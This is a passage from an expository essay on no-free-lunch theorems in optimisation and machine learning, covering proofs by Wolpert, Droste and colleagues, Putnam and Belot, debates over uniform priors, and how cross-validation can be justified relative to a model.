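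If functions are not equally likely, the condition for a tie is that any two functions with the same tally have the same probability. Functions with different tallies may have different probabilities. Suppose oven 111 has probability 1/2 and each of 001, 010 and 100 has probability 1/6. Every cook then gets his first good loaf on the first try with probability 2/3, on the second with probability 1/6 and on the third with probability 1/6. Yet the results are not independent, because a good loaf followed by a bad one guarantees that the third setting is bad. Toussaint's slides give the condition as full independence of the values, which is too strict. Independent values with a common distribution are enough for a tie, as English had found in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, but a tie does not require them.

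Two particular algorithms can tie on even smaller sets. The two cooks who differ only in whether they try the middle or the hottest setting second get the same two lists from ovens 001 and 010, swapped between the ovens, so they tie on those two ovens alone. McDermott traces a series of such refinements and finds that they add little for a practitioner. Like the sharpened theorem, each implies that random search beats a given algorithm on some problems, but none shows that anyone needs to solve those problems.

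*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) illustrates both halves of the sharpened theorem with a computer study. Sroka ran all 24 fixed orders of trying four points on the 16 functions that assign each point one of two values. On the full set, the results agreed with the theorem. On two new test sets, built by adding the functions to one another and subtracting them, some orders did consistently better than others. Calling this a violation is misleading, because the sharpened theorem allows unequal averages once a set is no longer closed or its members no longer have equal weight. The result is still a useful warning that someone who builds a benchmark by recombining simple functions may favour certain algorithms without meaning to.

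### Performance as a fit between algorithm and problems

Uniform or not, one formula gives an algorithm's expected score after m tries:

E(score | a, m) = Σ P(f) · E(score | f, a, m).

Here P(f) is the probability that f is the problem being solved, and the sum runs over all functions. This sum is an *inner product*, the result of multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. As in Wolpert's formula for learners, one list describes only the world and the other only the algorithm, and performance depends on how well the two match.

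In the oven example, the first two rows of the table below record whether a cook who starts at the hottest or the coolest setting gets a good loaf on the first try. The other two rows are possible worlds, one with only weak ovens and the other with only ovens that run too hot, where a loaf that is good at one setting is also good at every cooler one.

| | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
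|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coolest first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak ovens | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ovens that run hot | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Multiplying the "hottest first" row by "weak ovens" entry by entry and adding the products gives 3/4, while "coolest first" gives 1/4. For ovens that run hot, the scores are reversed. The no-free-lunch theorem is the observation that every cook's row must contain four 1s, so every cook scores 1/2 in a world where each oven has probability 1/8. Wolpert and Macready picture each algorithm as a vector. All the vectors extend equally far along the diagonal that represents the uniform distribution, but they point in different directions around it. A non-uniform world lies off that diagonal, and the best algorithm for it is the one whose vector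 has the largest inner product with it.

Wolpert and Macready accept the common objection that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but they deny that this alone justifies any choice of algorithm. Someone who knows only that problems have some regularity can't tell which algorithm will exploit it. Wolpert also proves that all search algorithms perform equally when averaged evenly over all possible distributions P(f). By symmetry, each function has the same average probability across all distributions, which reduces the problem to the uniform case.

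That second average also depends on weighting all distributions equally, and someone who rejects the first average will probably reject the second as well. But a weaker point holds without any averaging. Anyone who prefers one algorithm to another needs some reason to expect the distributions that suit it.

Wolpert and Macready and McDermott differ on how specific that reason must be. Wolpert and Macready think that years of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced algorithms that fit the instances researchers care about, even though nobody has written down the distribution. They stress building knowledge of the problem into the algorithm. McDermott thinks that people often overstate this lesson. General-purpose methods may already suit a broad set of problems that includes the ones people want to solve, so nobody has to tailor them to each problem. The formula is compatible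 with both views, since it requires a fit but does not specify how broad the fit must be or whether someone must have designed it.

In principle, one could derive the best algorithm for a given P(f). Toussaint frames this as a sequence of decisions, where each step uses the current belief about f to choose a point, then updates the belief with the observed value. Finding the exact solution takes far too much computation. *Bayesian optimisation* is a substitute that takes less. It represents the belief as a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which values at different points can be correlated, and at each step it uses a simple rule to pick the most promising point to try.

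Wolpert and Macready also fixed one function and averaged over algorithms. Suppose two algorithms have each been running on a problem for a while, and one has found better values. Whatever the function, continuing with the worse one does just as well when averaged over all the pairs of algorithms that could have produced those two records. The common-sense rule of continuing with the better one therefore needs an assumption about the algorithms, even given complete knowledge of how problems are distributed. Cross-validation similarly needs an assumption about the candidates.

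### Where the equality fails

Algorithms can differ in average performance if their score depends on more than the values they have found. Wolpert and Macready found an important case of this in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*. In *self-play*, players train against each other to produce a champion, who then meets an outside opponent.

In their smallest example, a player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and each combination gives the player a score of 1/2 or 1, so there are 16 possible games. Suppose that in training the player tries each move once, against the second reply, and scores 1/2 with move one and 1 with move two. In the real contest, the opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the player. Move one will then certainly score 1/2. Move two could score 1/2 or 1, depending on the untried reply, so its average is 3/4.

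Suppose one player always enters the contest with the move that scored higher in training, another always enters with the move that scored lower, and both make the same choice after a tie. Over all 16 games, the first averages 11/16 and the second 9/16. The first does better in four games and worse in none. This is a free lunch in the full sense, and it requires no assumption about which games are likely. It arises because a single bad result limits what a move can guarantee, whatever the untried replies would yield.

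The choice of training games also matters. Suppose payoffs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and there are many replies to each move. A player who uses all the training games to test every reply to one move can expect a guaranteed payoff about 37 percent higher than a player with no training. If the player instead tests one reply to each of many moves in the same number of games, the gain almost vanishes. Wolpert and Macready add that biological coevolution usually has no champion who must face a final opponent. If combinations of strategies never recur exactly, which they consider a reasonable approximation, the original equality holds for biological coevolution.

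Algorithms can also differ in average performance when the function changes during the search. If the points are arranged in a ring and every value moves one place along after each try, an algorithm that moves with the values gets the same value every time, unlike one that stays in place. Wolpert and Macready described this case in 1997, along with a theorem that algorithms perform equally after the first try when averaged over all the ways the function could change.

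Researchers dispute whether the theorem extends to continuous spaces. Auger and Teytaud argued that it does not. According to McDermott, Rowe and colleagues replied that this conclusion comes from framing the question wrongly. Toussaint explains that any replacement for the uniform distribution would have to make the value at each point independent of the value at every other point, however close, and Auger and Teytaud hold that no proper probability measure over functions does this. Toussaint leaves the mathematics to others but doubts that the answer matters much. If values are unrelated except at very close points, an algorithm that never returns to the neighbourhood of an earlier try still can't be smart. And a function smooth enough to have a gradient already violates the theorem's assumptions, since the slope at one point predicts the values nearby.

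### Almost no free lunch

The theorem may therefore seem to pose little problem for ordinary search algorithms, whose performance can differ once the patternless functions that dominate the original average are excluded. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1998) argued similarly in *Perhaps Not a Free Lunch But At Least a Free Appetizer* that the theorem's scenario does not model real optimisation, and that some techniques are more efficient than others in more realistic scenarios.

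The same three computer scientists then proved a result that weakens that reassurance, the *almost no free lunch* theorem, published in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001). *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics* (Jansen 2012), a set of university lecture slides, gives a short proof. The theorem covers any search algorithm, randomised or not, that works from function values alone. For each such algorithm, there are at least N^(2^(n/3) − 1) functions on the strings of n binary digits, with values from 0 to N, whose maximum the algorithm fails to find within 2^(n/3) tries with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n/3).

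With n = 30 there are about a billion points, and the theorem is about the first 1,024 tries. The proof runs as follows.

1. Sort the points into blocks by their first 20 digits. This gives 1,048,576 blocks of 1,024 points each.
2. Run the algorithm on f for 1,024 tries. It can enter at most 1,024 blocks, so there must be some block that it enters with probability no greater than 1,024 in 1,048,576, or 1 in 1,024.
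3. Build a new function that equals f outside this block. Inside the block, put the value N, higher than anything in f, at one point, and fill in the other 1,023 points at will.
4. Until the algorithm enters the block, it receives exactly the values that it would receive from f, so it behaves exactly as it would on f. With probability at least 1,023/1,024, it never comes across the new maximum in its first 1,024 tries.

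The 1,023 free points can each have any of N values, which gives N^1,023 functions for a single position of the maximum. Most of these functions are complicated because the values inside the block are arbitrary. But a function can also equal f everywhere except at the single point where it has the value N. Describing such a function takes only the description of f and the 30 digits that locate the exception. There are 1,024 such functions, one for each point in the block. In general, their number grows exponentially with n, while the added complexity grows only in proportion to n. Jansen notes that this holds whether one measures complexity by evaluation time, circuit size or the length of the shortest program.

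So we can't defend an algorithm just by saying that real problems are simple. For any simple function on which it does well, there are many others, almost as simple, on which it nearly always fails. These others are contrived, since each has its best point where one particular algorithm seldom looks, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the same of problems about ovens or delivery routes. Droste and his colleagues conclude that a search method embodies some idea of where good points lie and can succeed only on functions that give it the right hints. Their proof starts from a given algorithm and constructs functions that defeat it, without averaging over functions.

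## Why no learner succeeds everywhere, even without averaging

Someone who sees no reason to give every possible problem equal weight can reject the averaged theorem. A weaker result, the *no-universal-learner theorem*, avoids this objection because it compares learners on one problem at a time and so needs no weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state in general form that for every learner there is a problem on which it does badly but another learner does well.

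The averaged theorem implies that every learner fails on some target where another rule succeeds. If a learner's error on unseen inputs averages 1/2 over all targets with two outputs, its error is at least 1/2 on some target. A rule that ignores its data and always outputs that target makes no errors on it. This argument doesn't assume that the targets are equally likely, because it uses the average only to show that a bad case exists, just as an average height of 170 centimetres in a room shows that somebody there is at least that tall.

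The statement depends on which problems count as possible. Suppose the oatmeal is either tasty every day or bad every day. A learner that repeats yesterday's verdict then makes at most one mistake, so this small set of problems has a universal learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that people can devise such cases. They claim only that the theorem holds in most standard settings.

### With half the inputs unseen

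Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show in *Understanding Machine Learning* that a learner without prior knowledge can't be ready for every task. Their theorem covers learners that sort inputs into two classes after seeing m independently drawn examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a problem on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some classifier makes no errors on that problem. They measure error over all inputs, including those seen in training, so the result doesn't depend on Wolpert's preference for off-training-set error.

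The proof runs as follows.

1. Choose 2m inputs and let each turn up with probability 1/(2m), while the others never occur. There are 2^(2m) ways to label the chosen inputs.
2. The m examples cover at most m of these inputs, so at least half remain unseen.
3. As in the proof of the averaged theorem, the learner's error at each unseen input averages 1/2 over all labellings.
4. Even if the learner gets every seen input right, its average error over all labellings is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So some labelling gives it an expected error of at least 1/4.
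5. Error can't exceed 1. If it reached 1/8 with a probability below 1/7, the expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8, which is exactly 1/4. That contradicts step 4.

The textbook leaves the last step as an exercise, and lecture notes from the University of British Columbia work it out. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out the whole proof for Isabelle, a program that checks every step, and got a slightly stronger result, with an error strictly above 1/8.

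The error figure of 1/8 is low only because the proof makes choices that favor the learner. Random draws sometimes repeat, so for large m about 61 percent of the 2m inputs stay unseen, and the average error is at least 30 percent. If we choose 100m inputs instead of 2m, at least 99 percent stay unseen and the average error is at least 49.5 percent. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) give the limiting case, which is that for any learner and any fixed number of examples, some noise-free problem keeps the expected error as close to 1/2 as we like.

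The rival that succeeds doesn't need to be given the answer in advance. Suppose it has a list of a thousand classifiers, one of them correct, and picks any that fits a hundred examples. A classifier with an error above 1/8 fits all hundred with a probability below (7/8)^100, or about 1 in 630,000. The chance that any such classifier on the list fits them all is therefore below about 1 in 630. The learner that fails may have had the same hundred examples, but it lacked a short list that included the correct classifier.

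The same proof helps to answer how long such a list can be. A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of inputs if its classifiers can produce every possible labelling of that set. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. In the textbook's running example, a buyer assumes that tasty papayas fill an upright rectangle on a chart of colour against hardness. The class of such rectangles has VC dimension 4. Rectangles can produce all 16 labellings of four papayas placed in a diamond, but with five papayas, any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains the remaining one. If the buyer allows any number of rectangles, she can fit every labelling of every finite set by drawing a tiny rectangle around each tasty papaya, so the VC dimension of that class is infinite.

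The proof needs only 2m inputs that can have any labelling. A class of infinite VC dimension has such inputs for every m, so the proof applies even if the learner knows that the target belongs to the class. However many examples the learner receives, for some target in the class its error will be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If the VC dimension is finite, some fixed number of examples is enough for every target in the class, however the inputs are distributed. Infinite classes such as rectangles can therefore be learnable.

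### A sequence that contradicts every prediction

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proved a theorem of this kind in 1963, without random examples. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to define by formula how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam thought Carnap was aiming for a universal learning machine, and set out to prove that there couldn't be one.

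To state Putnam's argument, suppose the oatmeal breakfasts go on forever. A learner is now a computer program that predicts each bowl from the record so far. It *masters* a sequence of bowls if, after some day, it never makes another mistake.

1. Take any learner and ask for its prediction on the first morning, when the record is empty. Make the first bowl the opposite.
2. Give it this one-bowl record, ask for its next prediction, and make the second bowl the opposite of that. Continue in the same way for ever.
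3. The learner is wrong every day, so it doesn't master the sequence.
4. The sequence is still perfectly regular, because anyone can compute it by running the learner and reversing its answers.
5. Now build a second learner. As long as the record agrees with this sequence, it predicts the sequence's next term. If the record ever departs from the sequence, it copies the first learner from then on.
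6. The second learner gets every term of the new sequence right. Any other sequence departs from that one on some day, after which the two learners agree, so the second also masters everything that the first does.

The second learner is strictly better than the first, but the argument applies to it too. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

A few rounds worked by hand show how it works. The first learner below predicts T on the first morning and then repeats the previous day's verdict. Step 5 produces each of the other learners from the one above it.

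| Learner | Sequence on which it is always wrong |
|---|---|
| Same as yesterday | N T N T N T … |
| Expects N T N T … until that fails, then same as yesterday | T N T N T N … |
| Expects T N T N … until that fails, then does as the learner above | N N T N T N … |

Someone looking at the table would stop patching and write a learner that recognises any alternation, whenever it starts. That learner is an improvement, but there is also a sequence for which its predictions are wrong every day.

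### How many sequences a learner can master

Putnam's argument produces one failure for each learner. Belot (2020) shows in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* that the failures vastly outnumber the successes, whether or not the learner is a computer program.

If all the learner's predictions come true after some finite record, say N N T, that record determines the whole infinite sequence. Every sequence the learner masters arises in this way, from the record up to the learner's last mistake. We can number the finite records, starting with the shortest, so the learner masters only countably many sequences. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list can contain all infinite sequences of two symbols. The learner therefore fails on uncountably many.

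Belot also compares each learner with its *evil twin*, which always predicts the opposite. If one of them is right about a sequence from some day on, the other is wrong about it from that day on, so they never succeed on the same sequence. Neither succeeds on more sequences than the other, since both succeed on a countably infinite set, and every finite record can be extended to some sequence in each set. These facts alone give no reason to prefer the original, even if it expects the future to resemble the past and its twin expects the reverse.

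The other comparison, *better but no best*, generalises Putnam's second learner. Given any learner and any countable list of further sequences, there is a learner that masters the whole list and everything the first learner masters. Belot builds it from two rules: the original learner, and a rule that finds the first sequence on the list that agrees with the record so far and predicts that sequence's next term. The new learner starts with one rule and switches to the other after each mistake. If either rule masters a sequence, that rule eventually stops making mistakes on it, so the new learner does too.

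Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that this goes against Wolpert's claim that all learners are equivalent, since here some are strictly better than others. The averaged theorem ruled that out for a finite set of problems, but the two results are compatible. If a coin toss decides every bowl, any countable set of sequences has probability zero. The better learner and the worse one therefore both succeed with probability zero, so their averages are equal.

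Requiring mistakes to stop altogether may be too strict. Belot also considers learners that may keep making mistakes forever, as long as mistakes make up a share of the record that shrinks to zero. By this standard, "always tasty" succeeds on uncountably many sequences, because the bowls on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on can be anything if the rest are tasty. Successes and failures are now equally numerous, but he shows that the successes are still *meagre*, a term from topology that he explains with a game. Two players take turns extending a record by as many bowls as they like, and the second player tries to keep the resulting infinite sequence out of a given set. The set is meagre if the second player has a strategy that always works. Here, the second player can double the length of the record at every turn by adding bowls that contradict the learner. Mistakes then make up at least half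 of the record after each of those turns, so their share can't shrink to zero.

He proves similar results for learners that announce probabilities, and for programs that face only sequences that some program could produce.

These comparisons of size prove less than they seem to. There are only countably many computer programs, so they can produce only countably many sequences. A predictor that succeeded on all of them would still fail on uncountably many others, but hardly anyone would call it a poor predictor for that reason. Belot's construction shows that such a predictor exists, but Putnam's argument shows that it can't be a computer program. Ray Solomonoff's universal predictor was meant to avoid this problem, but Sterkenburg argues that it escapes Putnam's argument in one respect but not in another. Belot notes that most of his results depend on a choice of topology, and that learning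 becomes easy under strong enough assumptions, for instance that every bowl is a toss of the same biased coin.

### Methods that always get there in the end

The nearest thing to a free lunch comes from statistics. A learner is *universally consistent* if, for any source of independent examples, its error approaches the lowest that any classifier could have on that source as the number of examples grows. Nobody knew whether such a learner existed until 1977, when, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf recount, Charles Stone proved that the very simple *k-nearest-neighbour* rule is one. This rule finds the k training examples closest to a new input and predicts whichever label most of them have.

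The choice of k matters. Suppose the only feature is how long the oats have soaked, and every bowl is tasty with probability 0.9 whatever the soaking time. The best rule is to predict "tasty" every time, which is wrong for one bowl in ten. A diner who goes by the single nearest example is wrong whenever that example and the new bowl disagree, which happens with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18,

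and more examples don't bring this down. If he takes a vote among a hundred neighbours, the majority will almost certainly be tasty. But a hundred neighbours out of a hundred and fifty examples would include bowls that soaked for very different times, which is harmful when soaking does make a difference. Stone's theorem requires k to grow without limit while k/n, its share of the n examples, shrinks to zero. The square root of n would do: 100 neighbours for 10,000 examples, and 1,000 for a million.

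Stone's result doesn't conflict with Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's theorem. Consistency fixes the problem first and allows as many examples as that problem needs, while they fix the number of examples first and then find a problem that needs more. A diner who has tried a thousand bowls can't tell from the bowls alone whether a thousand is enough for his problem.

Luc Devroye, a computer scientist, proved that no learner can guarantee a reasonable learning speed on every problem, even when each problem is considered by itself. For any learner and any schedule of errors that starts at no more than 1/16 and falls to zero, however slowly, there is a single problem without noise on which the learner's expected error never drops below the schedule. If the schedule is 1/(16 + log₁₀ n), where n is the number of examples, the learner's expected error on that problem is still at least 2.5 percent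 after 10^24 examples, although a perfect classifier exists.

Such problems have infinitely many rare kinds of input. Each kind hardly ever turns up, but there are so many that the next bowl is quite often of a kind never tasted before, and the labels are arranged so that the learner's guesses about new kinds keep going wrong. A universally consistent learner's error still approaches the lowest possible error on each of these problems as it sees more examples, but there is no guarantee of how quickly. Consistency is therefore of little use to a diner with a finite number of breakfasts unless he assumes something about the oatmeal.

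### Problems made to fit the learner

The problem that defeats a learner depends on the learner. Writing down Putnam's sequence requires running the learner and reversing its answers, and a different learner may find the same sequence easy. The sequence N T N T … contradicts "same as yesterday" every morning, but "opposite of yesterday" predicts it correctly after one mistake. The theorem doesn't make it likely that a learner will ever face its bad problem, since whether oats are good doesn't depend on what a diner expects. The same limit applies to the functions that Droste and his colleagues built to defeat a search algorithm.

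This reply is too quick for simple learners. Two cooks who work on alternate days would produce N T N T … without knowing anything about the diner's rule, so a sequence built to contradict someone can also arise by itself. Such a coincidence becomes less plausible as learners improve, because a learner's contrary sequence can't be one that it masters. Belot cites a result by the computer scientist Jānis Bārzdiņš that makes this precise. For any computable limit on computing time, some program masters every sequence that programs can produce within that limit. Its contrary sequence must therefore take longer to compute than the limit allows, and we can set the limit as high as we like. Such a program might be extremely slow and make many mistakes before it stopped making them, but the theorem alone can't show that it would fail on any sequence that occurs in nature.

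The standard for universal learning is also extremely high. A universal learner would have to do well wherever any other learner does, and for every target there is a learner with the answer built in. In the finite setting, it would therefore have to do well on every target, including those without a pattern. A learner could fall short of this and still do well on every problem that anyone ever gives it.

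The three-line argument against general machine intelligence begins with the claim that no method is best on all problems. This claim therefore holds even if we reject the uniform average, but only if "all problems" includes those that someone could construct using a copy of the method.

Sometimes such a person exists. A fraudster who has obtained a bank's rule for spotting suspicious payments can test each payment against it and send only those that pass, which is a practical use of Putnam's construction. Being unpredictable helps against such an opponent. If a learner tosses a fair coin for every prediction, it will be right exactly half the time on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the opponent must fix each outcome before the toss.

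## Whether every possible problem should count equally

Every learner fails on some problem, whatever weight each problem gets. The claim that all learners do equally well on average is stronger, and it depends on equal weights. The main objection to equal weights is that anyone who uses them has already assumed that nobody can learn from experience.

### A coin that has landed heads a thousand times

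Suppose a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row and someone has to predict the next toss. Of the 2^1,001 possible records of 1,001 tosses, only two begin with a thousand heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If all records are equally likely, the probability of another head is therefore 1/2, the same as before the first toss. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, gives the general rule that the next case has probability 1/2 whatever proportion of the earlier cases went the same way. He treats Wolpert's theorem as a generalisation of this rule.

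Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the point back at least to the logician George Boole, who in 1854 considered a bag in which each ball is equally likely to be black or white. If the bag holds infinitely many balls, the chance of drawing another white one is still 1/2 even after a long run of them. In 1950 Carnap examined a measure of confirmation that gives every possible history equal weight, and complained that using it amounts to a resolution "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future".

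Rao and colleagues raised the same point against Schaffer's conservation law. They showed that the law reduces to a trivial statement about each unseen example: if both answers count equally, any prediction has an average error of 1/2. They proposed weighting each target by its probability instead. Under this measure, all learners perform equally well only if the universe has certain symmetries, and Rao and colleagues saw no reason to believe in advance that it does.

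Equal weights amount to a very strong opinion, though they may look like an expression of ignorance. Suppose someone gives a probability of one in a million to the coin having two heads, and spreads the rest evenly over all records. After twenty heads she should find the two possibilities about equally probable, because a random record also has a chance of about one in a million of starting with twenty heads. After forty she should be nearly certain that the coin has two heads. She would still expect a fair toss after a thousand heads only if her initial probability for a two-headed coin had been below about one in 10^301. Schurz makes a similar charge about endless records, saying that people who adopt the uniform distribution are "a priori certain that the world is irregular". Under that distribution, the probability is 1 that heads make up half of the record in the long run and that no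 computer program could produce it.

### Wolpert's replies

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, calls it a category error to read the theorems as resting on an assumption about what one should believe. He uses the uniform average only as a tool for comparing learners. Whatever a learner gains on some targets is matched by equal losses on others. Even if most of the losing targets seem absurd, the learner's success still depends on which group the real target belongs to, and nothing in the learner's design determines that.

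Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, thinks the theorem implicitly assumes a uniform distribution over targets, because averaging the losses over all targets is the same calculation as taking an expectation under that distribution.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish two claims that Wolpert made at different times. In 1992 he wrote that nobody can rule out a patternless universe a priori, and that a priori reasoning alone therefore can't show how to generalise. By 1996 he was claiming that there *are* no a priori distinctions between learners. The earlier claim is weaker and requires only that a patternless universe be possible. The distinction seems right. One can add up losses without believing in a uniform distribution, but concluding from the sum that the learners are "equivalent" relies on giving every problem equal weight.

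Wolpert's second reply, which he and Macready also made for search, is that a non-uniform world does not by itself favour any particular method. If heads and tails mostly alternated, for example, people who bet on repetition would do badly. In 1996 he called it "misguided at best" to defend a favourite algorithm merely by pointing out that the real world isn't uniform.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it curious that critics have largely accepted these terms. Rao and colleagues conjectured that our world has strong regularities and left it to physicists to find out more. In 2005 Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost proposed a "weak assumption of machine learning", that the process that presents people with problems favours some problems over others. Wolpert would agree. Giraud-Carrier and Provost's strong assumption, that people know the distribution of problems at least roughly, would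 help someone choose a learner, but she would then have to justify that assumption.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask why there should be a probability distribution over problems at all. If the probabilities are somebody's degrees of belief, that person has to defend them, and statisticians and philosophers have long given up the idea that equal probabilities are the neutral choice. Wolpert seems to mean physical chances, since he once wrote that someone with enough knowledge of physics and human psychology could calculate the distribution exactly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to think that learning problems arise by physical chance, let alone with equal chances.

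Wolpert's third reply is that, as with search, all algorithms again perform equally well when one averages evenly over all distributions. In 1996 he concluded that uniform distributions are "the average case (!)" rather than a pathological one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the same objection applies to this average, and Schurz adds that it is only the first average in another form.

Two tosses of a coin show how much depends on what one averages over.

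| Record | Even average over all distributions on the four records | Even average over coins of every possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Both methods average evenly over distributions, but the first allows the tosses to depend on one another in any way, while the second considers only independent tosses of a single coin. After one head, the probability of another is 1/2 by the first method and 2/3 by the second. After a thousand heads, the second gives 1,001/1,002. Wolpert could fairly call the restriction to a single coin an assumption, but most people would make that assumption about a coin, and they wouldn't need a view about all possible problems to do so.

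The second column gives every *number* of heads the same probability, an approach that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. Wolpert attributes it to Schurz and objects that it contradicts thousands of experiments, because statistical physics gives equal probability to every *pattern*. For example, if every pattern of a thousand atomic spins, each pointing up or down, is equally likely, between 47 and 53 percent of the spins point up in about 95 percent of cases. If every number of up spins is equally likely, this happens in only about 6 percent of cases. Schurz replies that he never advocated Laplace's distribution, and that those who do are describing degrees of belief, not the behaviour of magnets. Wolpert's argument also faces the difficulty that past experiments in physics support a prediction about the next one only if past cases bear on new ones, and they don't when every possible record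 of experiments has equal weight.

The last reply is about the burden of proof. Wolpert wrote in 1996 that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the burden on Wolpert, because his claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on the uniform distribution, which he has given no good reason to adopt. A user who says that her learner will do well probably needs a reason, and so does anyone who says that it is no better than the others. If neither has one, we don't know which learner is better or whether they are equally good.

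### The two halves of Hume's argument

Hume's case against induction has two parts. We can't prove by logic alone that the next loaf of bread will nourish us, because supposing that it won't involves no contradiction. Hume argued that we can't show it from experience either, because anyone who appeals to past loaves already assumes that the future will resemble the past. The sceptical conclusion that we have no rational ground for expecting the bread to nourish us needs both parts.

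Sterkenburg and Grünwald place the no-free-lunch theorems in the first half. A mathematician shows that logic doesn't guarantee a learner's success by describing a possible situation in which the learner does badly. The no-universal-learner theorem fits this role best, since the averaged theorem assumes a distribution that logic doesn't supply. Neither theorem bears on whether experience can give someone a good reason to trust a learner.

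That question arises when people ask whether the world suits their methods. Hume thought that all inductive reasoning relies on one principle, the uniformity of nature. (Uniformity here means regularity, whereas a uniform distribution over problems makes nature patternless.) If only this principle can support learning from experience, then defending it by appeal to experience is circular.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1988 that Hume had made a logical slip. Even if every inductive inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. The commuter who expects a late bus relies on rain slowing traffic, and the cook who tries a setting near his best one relies on similar temperatures giving similar loaves. Neither needs a principle about the whole of nature, and several philosophers doubt that anyone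 could state such a principle precisely.

On this *local* view of induction, the commuter still has to defend her assumption about rain. She may have watched traffic on many wet mornings, but to use those observations she needs another assumption, and so on without end. Sober admits this. Samir Okasha thinks this regress is less troubling than resting every inference on a single enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that this settles the matter. They value the local view because it is closer to how people argue in practice. If the bus company doubts the commuter's forecast, it will ask about roads and drivers, not the uniformity of nature. Marc Lange disagrees with the local view, citing cases from the history of science in which people made inductions with little theory to draw on.

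Okasha also denies that there are general rules for drawing conclusions from data, yet he endorses Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. He sees no conflict, because applying Bayes's rule requires prior beliefs as well as data, and two people with different prior beliefs may draw different conclusions from the same data.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald extend this idea to machine learning. The theorems treat a learner as a rule that turns data into predictions. Many standard methods, however, also need what Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a *model*, which is the set of candidate classifiers or probability distributions that the user is prepared to consider. The user supplies the inductive bias by choosing the model, and the method is generic. Mathematicians can often prove that such a method makes good use of whatever model it receives.

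In Bayesian learning, the model comes with prior probabilities. If these express what the user believes, no other learner has a lower expected error according to those beliefs, so she has no reason to accept that the opposite method is just as good. Many practitioners choose their priors partly for convenience, but they can still rely on theorems showing that the learner's error approaches the lowest possible if the true distribution is in the model and the prior is suitable.

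For cross-validation the user supplies a list of candidate learners. Sterkenburg and Grünwald analyse a simple version that trains each of m candidates on the first half of n examples, tests them on the second half, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Its expected error is at most

(expected error of the best candidate) + √( ln m / n ),

where each candidate has trained on half the data. With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the second term is about 2.1 percentage points. With a million candidates it is still only about 3.7. Someone who uses nearest neighbours and doesn't know how many to consult can therefore try every number that makes sense and lose little by it.

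The same reasoning shows that anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate with the *most* errors, ends up equally close to the worst candidate on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore consider it misleading to say that cross-validation is no more justified than anti-cross-validation under the theorems.

Wolpert proves in his 2021 paper that under a single distribution over problems, anti-cross-validation can do better than tossing a coin while cross-validation does worse. The two bounds apply to such cases. With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, as before, if cross-validation is wrong more than half the time, even the best candidate must be wrong more than 47.9 percent of the time. If anti-cross-validation is wrong less than half the time, even the worst candidate must be wrong less than 52.1 percent of the time. So all 100 candidates are almost useless, and it hardly matters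 which one the method picks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw the same conclusion for empirical risk minimisation.

It also follows that cross-validation beats its opposite whenever the best and worst candidates differ by more than twice the margin, or 4.3 percentage points here. Supposing a gap that large is an assumption about how the candidates relate to the problem, which is the kind Wolpert asked for, and it involves no distribution over problems. This doesn't answer all his points, because these bounds, like the one for empirical risk minimisation, also count errors on seen inputs and don't show how much the diner should trust the particular record she has.

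A reviewer of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's paper objected that anyone who keeps the candidate with the best record is assuming that the evidence isn't misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, but say this assumption is part of the problem's description, in which all examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. The guarantee no longer applies if the source changes, for example if somebody swaps a coin after the thousandth toss.

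Cross-validation also works only if the list of candidates isn't too long. Suppose a researcher has 100 examples with 100 features each and wants to find out which features matter. There are 2^100 sets of features to choose from, which raises the second term in the bound to 83 percentage points, so the guarantee is useless.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's account works best for older methods, and less well for the deep neural networks behind current AI systems. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so choosing the network rules out very little. Much of the bias seems to come from the training method, which tends to find solutions that are simple in certain respects. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that method and model are not cleanly separate in deep learning.

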